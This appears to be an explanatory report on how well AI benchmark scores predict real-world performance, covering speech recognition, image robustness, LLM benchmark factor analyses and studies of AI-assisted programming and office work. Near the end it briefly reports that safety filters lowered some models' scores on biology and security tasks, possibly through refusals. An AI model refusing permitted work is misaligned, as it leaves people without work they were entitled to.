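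Radford and colleagues also added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech. With almost no noise, many of the 14 did better than Whisper. When the added noise was pub chatter and the signal-to-noise ratio was below 10 decibels, Whisper did better than all of them. As in Baidu's comparison with Google, a test only in quiet conditions would not have shown how the systems differed in noise.

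Some background sounds cause more recognition errors than others. Older tests, such as the CHiME challenges and Speech Robust Bench, already use noisy or artificially corrupted speech. Ayllon and colleagues separated clips with background music from clips with crowds, traffic or restaurant sounds. The ten best systems had error rates between 2.6% and 4.0% over music, and between 12.5% and 19.5% over noise. CrisperWhisper's error rate rose from 7.3% over music to 57.2% over noise. A combined score for background sound would hide most of this difference. Ayllon and colleagues suggest that a system can filter out music, whereas the sound of a crowd contains other people's speech. The music and noise clips also had different speakers, so some of the difference may come from the speech itself.

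Error rates also vary with the speaker's mood, which few benchmarks test. All ten leading systems had error rates 3 to 5 points higher on excited or amused speech than on angry or frightened speech. Ayllon and colleagues think training data contains too little laughter and excitement.

### Specialist subjects and speakers of different ages

A word error rate averaged over all words can hide errors in the words that matter most in a lecture on medicine or law. Tu and colleagues therefore collected about ten hours of English speech in each of twelve fields and calculated a separate error rate for specialist terms, which a language model had marked in the reference transcripts.

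Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had an error rate of 5.4% on terms from the humanities, 12.3% in medicine, 12.8% in law and 25.8% in artificial intelligence. Whisper's third version had rates of 6.1%, 13.8%, 15.6% and 28.5% in the same four fields. Qwen's rates were thus 9% to 18% lower than Whisper's, a gain about as modest as the one on accents. No system got below 22% in artificial intelligence. This may be because many names in that field are new, in which case the same system will also have high error rates on the names of new drugs and companies.

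Age was also on Hannun's list, and nine years later systems still made many errors on speech from children and older adults. In *GigaSpeechBench*, the lowest error rate of any system was 17.9% on English-speaking children and 13.5% on older adults. Whisper's third version had error rates of 21.2% and 16.7%. The benchmark has no comparable set for other adults, so these figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from age.

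### What narrows the gaps

Adding noise to the training speech is the easiest remedy. When Likhomanenko and colleagues continued training their joint network with added noise and echo, its error rate on CHiME-6 fell from 56.9% to 51.7%, a relative reduction of 9%. Its average error rate on the ordinary tests rose only from 6.6% to 6.8%. The network had never trained on CHiME-6, so the benefit carried over to unfamiliar recordings. It nearly matched the official CHiME-6 system, which had trained on such recordings and reached 51.3%. A stronger system that had also trained on them reached 38.6%, so artificial noise didn't replace real recordings.

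The results in *ASR4REAL* suggest that the kind of improvement developers make matters a great deal for accents. The wav2vec 2.0 models in the table learned first from untranscribed audiobooks and then from LibriSpeech's transcripts. RASR is the public version of Likhomanenko's joint model. The figures are again for the median speaker.

| Model | Untranscribed speech | Transcribed speech | LibriSpeech clean | Many accents, read | Indian speakers, read | Buckeye conversations |
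|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, 95 million parameters | 960 hours | 960 hours | 3.40% | 9.50% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 317 million | 960 hours | 960 hours | 2.52% | 6.90% | 15.4% | 33.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 317 million | 60,000 hours | 100 hours | 2.48% | 7.34% | 18.9% | 34.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 317 million | 60,000 hours | 960 hours | 2.15% | 7.92% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| RASR, 317 million | none | 4,500 hours, varied | 3.20% | 6.45% | 14.7% | 27.4% |

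The first two models trained on the same speech, all of it from audiobooks. The larger one made 26% fewer errors on LibriSpeech, 27% fewer on read speech with many accents and 47% fewer on Indian speakers. On the set with many accents, the error rate for the hardest accent fell from 23.8% to 13.7%. Many of these accents were probably rare or absent in the training data, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a gain on unseen accents. It suggests that a better network can help with them even without accented training data. The gain was smaller on conversational speech, at 14% on Buckeye, and the larger model did worse on CORAAL.

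By contrast, when the large model was trained on 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks instead of 960, it made 15% fewer errors on LibriSpeech but 15% more on the set with many accents and 29% more on Indian speakers. Increasing the transcribed LibriSpeech data from 100 to 960 hours also lowered the error rate on LibriSpeech and raised it on both accent sets. These are single models, and their decoding settings suited LibriSpeech, so the smaller differences may not mean much. But they are consistent with the results for RASR, where a network of the same size, trained on a varied mixture of speech, did worse than the large wav2vec models on LibriSpeech and better than all of them on accents and conversation.

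With the standard settings, RASR's language model, built from a large collection of web pages, reduced the error rate on read accented speech from 8.3% to 6.45% but increased it on Buckeye from 24.9% to 27.4%. When Riviere and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the Buckeye test recordings themselves, the rate there fell to 22.6%. Ayllon and colleagues found that newer systems such as Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Google's Chirp 3, which combine speech recognition and language modelling more closely, did especially well on conversation. They credit the built-in language model but did not test this by removing it.

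Tuning a finished model on recordings from one setting can improve it there without helping anywhere else. Radford and colleagues cite an image-recognition model for which tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy on that test by 9.2% but brought no average improvement on seven other sets of photographs of the same objects. A hospital that adapts a speech recogniser to its own doctors would therefore need to test it again before using it with patients, whose accents, ages and rooms may differ.

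## Comparisons of many models: whether progress on one test predicts progress on others

To study whether models that improve on one test usually improve on others, researchers run dozens or hundreds of models on two tests and check whether the scores fall near a rising line, as they did on the old and new ImageNet tests. Testing only a few systems can show that one speech recogniser performs poorly on an accent, but it can't establish whether gains on different tests usually go together.

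### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They fitted lines relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on other tests, using 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet's usual images, with no special method for coping with changed conditions. On ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test, the line accounted for nearly all the variation between these models (r² = 1.00 after rounding). On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds, r² was 0.95.

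Before fitting a line, they converted every accuracy to log-odds. Two models are enough to show roughly how this works. AlexNet got 56.5% on the old ImageNet test and 44.0% on the new one, and the best model in the study by Recht and colleagues got 82.9% and 72.2%. The line through these two points is

log-odds of new accuracy = 0.91 × log-odds of old accuracy − 0.48

EfficientNet-L2, a network that had also learned from 300 million images collected by Google, scored 88.3% on the old test. That is 7.6 right answers for every wrong one, or log-odds of 2.02. The line turns this into 1.36, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79.5% on the new test. With all 78 standard models, Taori and colleagues got almost the same prediction, 79.7%. The network's actual accuracy was 80.8%, or 1.1 points above their line. They call this height effective robustness:

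effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

Without the conversion to log-odds, this network's effective robustness would be 3.0 points, because the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ordinary accuracies predicts only 77.8% for the network. Most of those 3.0 points would come from extending the line beyond the models used to fit it.

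A model can also rise above the line by getting worse on the standard test, so Taori and colleagues checked whether each method raised accuracy on the shifted test. Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist tiny deliberate changes to an image, often did not. On one test with video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But those using ResNet-50, a common design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same design with ordinary training.

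Eighty-six of the models used a method meant to improve robustness, but few of these methods helped on unaltered photographs from new sources. Models that did well on images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage were only slightly more likely to have effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24). Training with artificial noise helped more in speech recognition, perhaps because the real recordings were noisy too.

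The choice of test items can also change the apparent pace of progress. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Someone who looked only at ImageNet-A scores would see a sudden leap in ability, even though ImageNet scores improved steadily.

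### Where the line holds and where it breaks

*Accuracy on the Line* extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to practical tasks. In one task, models learned to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013. The shifted test used images from 2016 to 2018 and counted each model's accuracy in the world region where it did worst. The line relating scores on the two tests accounted for 98% of the variation. In another task, models identified animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the shifted test used cameras at new locations. The line accounted for 88% of the variation for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for the others.

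On small images such as CIFAR-10's, even old methods that don't use neural networks fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it only along the line. More data of the same kind therefore improved results on both tests in a fixed proportion.

The clearest exception came from medicine, where models judged whether patches of breast tissue contained a tumour. The shifted test used slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, and the hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

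Noise can also break the pattern. When the researchers added simple random noise to CIFAR-10's test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, the line accounted for 93%. This agrees with the paper's theory of bell-shaped clouds, in which the line appears if the shift stretches the data equally in every direction.

### CLIP and varied training data

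OpenAI's CLIP, which Mania and Sra had noted as an exception to the line that ImageNet models follow, learns to match images with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories, without training on ImageNet's labelled images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. OpenAI's own paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that CLIP shrinks the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted tests by up to 75%.

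Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and earlier models that might have caused the improvement: the number of training images, their variety, the training captions, the written descriptions used in testing, and the training method that matches images with text. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images alone, because training on a random subset of a collection only moves a model along the line.

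To test whether captions make a model robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The model trained on captions stayed close to the usual line, so captions alone did not make it robust.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a varied collection of 15 million captioned photographs. They first trained a network on the images alone, then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet's categories and used the matches as ordinary labels. The training used no language model, yet the network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method on the same collection. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its images. Captions help indirectly, because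 developers can collect captioned images from many sources without labelling them by hand.

Later work supports this explanation but shows its limits. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models were robust after training on any of several large web collections, but not after training on ImageNet's captioned images. Further training on ImageNet made the robust models less robust, though they kept part of their advantage. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had an advantage on natural photographs, but that it generally disappeared on artificially altered ones. Varied training data seems to help models handle the kinds of variety it contains, which also fits Whisper's large gains outside LibriSpeech.

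### When a better score predicts a worse one

A model can improve on the standard test by learning a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them and camels by the sand. Suppose 95% of the animals in the original test stand on their usual background. One model uses only the animal's appearance and is right 90% of the time on any background. Another relies on the background and is right 98% of the time when it is usual but 40% when it is not. The second model scores higher on the original test, with 95.1%. On a new test with half the animals on unusual backgrounds, it scores 69%, while the first model still scores 90%.

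Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real-world datasets on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse under changed conditions. They point out that many robustness studies select models by standard accuracy, and so discard the models that would have done best under the changed conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features that a model can rely on, are enough to reverse the usual trend.

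If shortcuts are common, we would expect fewer tests to show a rising line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the pattern to the choice of tests. They worked out mathematically when a change of conditions exposes a model's shortcuts, and showed that the line disappears in those cases. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the line, so they argue that these datasets can't measure whether models rely on harmful shortcuts. They recommend looking for events that changed conditions abruptly, such as a pandemic.

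Whether this makes the tests badly chosen depends on their purpose. Someone predicting how a classifier will do on next year's satellite images can still use a test that shows a linear trend, provided next year's changes resemble those in the test. A hospital checking whether a model relies on the stain instead of the tissue needs a test in which the stain changes.

An average over a test can also hide a reversal. If only 10% of the animals in the new test stand on unusual backgrounds, the model that relies on backgrounds still scores higher, at 92.2% against 90%, although it fails on most of those images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program to search shifted tests for groups of images on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse. They trained thousands of models for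 this, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

Chance is unlikely to explain the groups, which sometimes made up more than half of a test and whose images shared recognisable features, although a search designed to find such images will always turn up some by luck. The rebuilt ImageNet test has much less room for such reversals, because the weaker models that Mania and Sra studied were seldom right where a stronger one was wrong.

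### From ImageNet to other image tasks

The lines described so far compare two tests of the same task. ImageNet accuracy is less reliable for predicting success on a different task. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) evaluated models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as classifying images from wildlife cameras or satellites. On several of the six, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. On some tasks, training on altered copies of the images helped even though better network designs did not.

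This is consistent with the linear trends that *Accuracy on the Line* found for wildlife-camera and satellite images. In the wildlife tests, models that did better on images from familiar cameras also did better on images from new ones. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, by contrast, compared models by their accuracy on ImageNet, which covers everyday photographs. Together, the results suggest that a developer of wildlife software should choose a model by testing it on wildlife images, even if they come from cameras other than the ones the software will be used with, instead of relying on its ImageNet score.

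*Accuracy on the Line* also cites earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on various other image tasks after further training. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt distinguish their six datasets from benchmarks that researchers gathered from the web to compare models. Those benchmarks resemble ImageNet more closely, so progress on ImageNet may carry over better to them than to practical work.

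### One main factor in language-model scores

Language models that rank highly on one benchmark usually rank highly on others. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and programming.

Researchers use principal component analysis to describe this pattern. It looks for the weighted sum of all the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, then for a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If p tests all correlate equally at r, the first component's share of the variance is

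share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

If every pair of 17 tests has a correlation of 0.73, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance, compared with 6% if the tests are uncorrelated. A large first component therefore mostly reflects the strong correlations between tests and isn't additional evidence of a single ability.

Factor analysis is a related method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared between tests, while factor analysis separates out the variation specific to each test, including measurement error. With either method, analysts often decide how many dimensions to keep by comparing them with those from random data of the same size.

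Several recent analyses found one large dimension in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used only 19 models and five older benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used the WILD dataset. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined benchmarks meant to reflect economically valuable work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

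| Analysis | Share of variance, largest dimension | Further dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 90% | Second has 7%, too small to keep |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 79% | Second has about 8%, no larger than chance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 75% | None kept |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Almost 70% | Up to two more, larger than chance |
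| Epoch AI | About half | Second is borderline |

The shares differ partly because the tests and models differ. The 90% comes from five tests, three of which cover mathematics or science. Epoch AI's collection is much more varied, and many models had no score on many of the tests, so the analysts estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. *ADELE technical blog* mentions two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors and the other a single factor. It argues that such an analysis needs tests that cover most relevant abilities, and that nobody yet knows which tests would do that for AI.

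### The second dimension and agents

Epoch AI's second component gives high weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out many steps with a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness" and suggests that it reflects Anthropic's focus on programming and agents.

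The second component in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is quite different, separating school arithmetic and short programming exercises from harder mathematics and science. Each analysis's second component probably depends on which tests and models were included. If it reflected a second basic ability of language models, it should look similar in both analyses.

The evidence is mixed on whether the common factor is as strong for agents. *One Capability or Many?* found that a single factor was enough, but its full title states that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks. This is possible because factor analysis shows only that scores rise together, not that they predict anything outside the chosen tests. In Epoch AI's analysis, software repair is among the tests with the largest weights on the general component. The computer-use tests OSWorld and The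 Agent Company are not in that group, but they weigh heavily on the second component. Progress on examinations may therefore predict progress on office tasks less well than it predicts progress on other examinations.

The shares in the table can't show whether the common factor is weakening over time, because each analysis uses different tests. One pair of tests suggests that the factor may be weaker for some newer benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, were almost unrelated to scores on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test (a correlation of 0.04). But most models now do well on HumanEval, and when scores on a test hardly differ, they are unlikely to correlate strongly with scores on other tests.

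### A shared ability or training on everything

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. The test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

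Tests of unrelated skills can correlate strongly if developers improve every skill each year. Suppose that release dates account for four-fifths of the variance in scores on each of twelve such tests, and the rest is independent. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.8, and the first component captures 82% of the variance, more than in most of the analyses above, without any shared ability. Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Among models released within a few months of each other, release dates might account for only a fifth of the variance. The correlation would then be 0.2 and the first component's share 27%.

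Image and speech models give some support to the contingent explanation. CLIP did well on many kinds of photographs because it had seen many kinds, and a speech recogniser trained on five collections beat specialist models on all of their own tests. Both models could seem generally better because their developers had trained them more broadly. Epoch AI also cites Claude's pattern of strengths and the large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries.

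Other evidence favours a shared ability. Epoch AI notes that language models trained mostly to predict ordinary web text outperformed specialised models on many language tasks. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every language model the same practice, models trained with more compute still did better on both the knowledge and mathematics tests.

Scores on different tests probably rise together partly because models gain a shared ability and partly because developers work on each skill separately. Whichever matters more, scores on the tests developers are working on should keep rising together as long as the money and training data last. Tasks that developers neglect, such as understanding Nkore speakers, should also improve if most progress comes from a shared ability, but may hardly improve at all if it comes from separate work on each skill.

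Removing the effect of release dates would be a useful first check. If two tests correlate at r₁₂, and their correlations with release date are r₁d and r₂d, the correlation that remains is

r = (r₁₂ − r₁d × r₂d) / √( (1 − r₁d²)(1 − r₂d²) )

If two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.9 with release date, their correlation after controlling for release date is −0.05, so knowing which of two models of the same age is better at one test wouldn't help predict which is better at the other. If the correlation stayed high after this adjustment, release dates couldn't be the whole explanation, but larger budgets still could be, because they let some developers work harder on every skill at once.

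Epoch AI suggests a different check, which is to find an unusual test that no developer has prepared for and see whether scores on it follow the general component. Outsiders can't easily tell which tests are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the best-known tests may give a misleading picture.

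A training experiment avoids both problems. Researchers could train a model further on mathematics alone and measure its skill at law, programming and office work as the training proceeds. If skill at law rose along with skill at mathematics, that would be direct evidence of a shared ability, because the model would have had no further training in law. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses a similar design on a small scale, repeatedly testing a language model on several unfamiliar datasets while it learns from another.

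## Studies of use: whether higher scores show up in real work

Suppose a hospital buys a dictation system that makes half as many errors on LibriSpeech as its old one, but doctors' letters still take as long to reach patients. The system may do much worse on a noisy ward than on audiobooks, just as GPT-4o Transcribe did worse on YouTube recordings than on read sentences. Word error rate may leave out part of the job, such as laying out the letter or checking the doses. Or the letters may be ready sooner but then sit waiting for a signature. It matters which explanation is right, because a better model would help with the noise but not with the wait for a signature.

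Programming is a good place to look for such gaps, because the software that teams use to share code records every change.

### What automatic checks leave out

In a real project, a code change that passes automatic checks like those in SWE-bench Verified must also satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to judge 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

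The maintainers were also strict with human-written changes, accepting only 68% of 47 that the projects had accepted in the past. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic checks. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than with those checks.

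Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the code or didn't fix the bug. In all these cases, the test left out something the project needed. OpenAI's audit also found many tests that reject correct solutions, but METR found this problem in only one of the 27 bugs it examined.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the checks, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that led the benchmark at their release. Progress on the checks also reflected some real improvement. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many changes went from failing the checks to failing only on code quality.

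METR doesn't conclude that models can't satisfy a maintainer. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. The comparison also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A more direct approach is to time people at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

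change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models of the time could fix 40–52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, using AI to split the work into smaller pieces or pad the code couldn't improve the result. The times included revisions made after colleagues reviewed the work, so they covered requirements that automatic checks miss. But the trial measured only the total effect. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found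 evidence for five, but did not rule out a mixture of causes.

Earlier experiments with small, self-contained tasks had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster. In the experiment that found 56%, people wrote a very simple web server, and the models' training data probably contained many similar programs. The contrast suggests that the setting matters a great deal, although the tools and the programmers also differed.

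METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

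METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference on the other six, cutting the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer submits only those six tasks, the experiment finds no saving.

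METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the keenest users of AI. Time had become harder to measure too, because people worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gets a speedup of about 20% using assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that deliberately favour AI. It presents this figure to show how much selection could matter, not as a best guess.

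### More code, less review

Company records avoid the problem of developers refusing to give up AI, but nobody assigns the tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the product. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

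In early 2025, an active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues used an equation of the form

log(pull requests) = developer + month + a × (uses AI) + b × log(1 + AI-written lines so far) + remainder

The developer term accounts for lasting differences between people, and the month term accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once. At April 2026 usage levels, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which means e^0.38 = 1.46 times as many pull requests. Only about 12% of extra output came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with continued use.

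The 46% estimate depends on the method. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these estimates are too low, because both methods count the company's steep rise in early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI. Developers who were becoming more productive anyway may also have used AI more, which would inflate the 46%.

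Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. METR's first trial also took place in old, large projects, so together these results suggest that models help less in such projects. Newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

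The company's human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

METR found that maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass the tests, but the company still merged 85% of its pull requests, and those it labelled as AI-written did as well as the rest. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the company's developers could correct a model's work before and after submitting it, and they faced more lenient reviewers. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, reversals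 don't capture every defect, or code that will be hard to maintain later.

Human code review has not declined as much everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of the gap.

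Counting pull requests also leaves out how much work each one contains. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. If the models' estimates are right, this measures the effort AI replaced, but not whether anyone needed the result.

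### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Their measures of finished work included commits, the smallest unit, which are sets of related changes that a developer saves together, and releases, which are versions packaged for others to use.

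With autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The figures for commits and releases are not quite comparable, because the one for releases leaves out agents that work alone. According to an MIT Sloan article by Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

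Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. If the two inputs matter equally, the formula for one stage is

output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, so output does too. Doubling the code with the same human effort raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows how a large gain at one stage can produce only a small gain at the next.

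This fits the idea that the organisation is the bottleneck, as with the overloaded reviewers in He and colleagues' study. But the GitHub data don't show finished code waiting for review. The extra commits might also be less valuable than the earlier ones, which would produce a similar pattern without any queue.

Finding customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the marketplaces. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

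### Office work with the instructions left messy

Researchers can choose how much of the messiness of real office work to include in a test, and GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, leaves most of it out. Epoch AI explains that experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. Patwardhan et al. (2026) report in *GDPval* that the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality. SemiAnalysis objects that each GDPval task supplies every detail the model needs, whereas gathering those details is a large part of most jobs.

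Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase benchmark has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, with nearly 2,000 files that include contradictory emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model when the benchmark launched in June, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

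The results are unusually direct evidence that messier conditions cause failures. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the instructions but about 40% of those that required five or more files, and weaker models' scores fell more. Criteria that need many files may also involve harder reasoning, so searching for information may not explain the whole drop.

The GDPx benchmark, which SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers eleven fields and normally allows eight hours per task, according to the business site Under30CEO. In one exercise, the model must search about 2,000 files on a fictional company takeover. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and computer security, so a low score there may reflect a refusal instead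 of a lack of skill.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over an occupation. They still expect AI to become more useful as scores rise.

### Scoring all or nothing

The low figures also come partly from the scoring. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and its failures are independent, it meets all m criteria of a task with probability p^m. For a task with 20 criteria, this gives:

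| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task counts as passed only when every detail is right, a model can get 90% of the details right and still fail most tasks. This strict scoring can also make later progress look sudden, since halving the error rate from 10% to 5% can triple the share of tasks with no errors. Whether it is fair depends on the job. One wrong figure can ruin a financial model, while an editor can easily fix a badly formatted heading.

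The stronger models met only about half of the individual criteria on AA-Briefcase, so they would have scored poorly even with partial credit. Strict grading therefore isn't the main reason for the 3% result.

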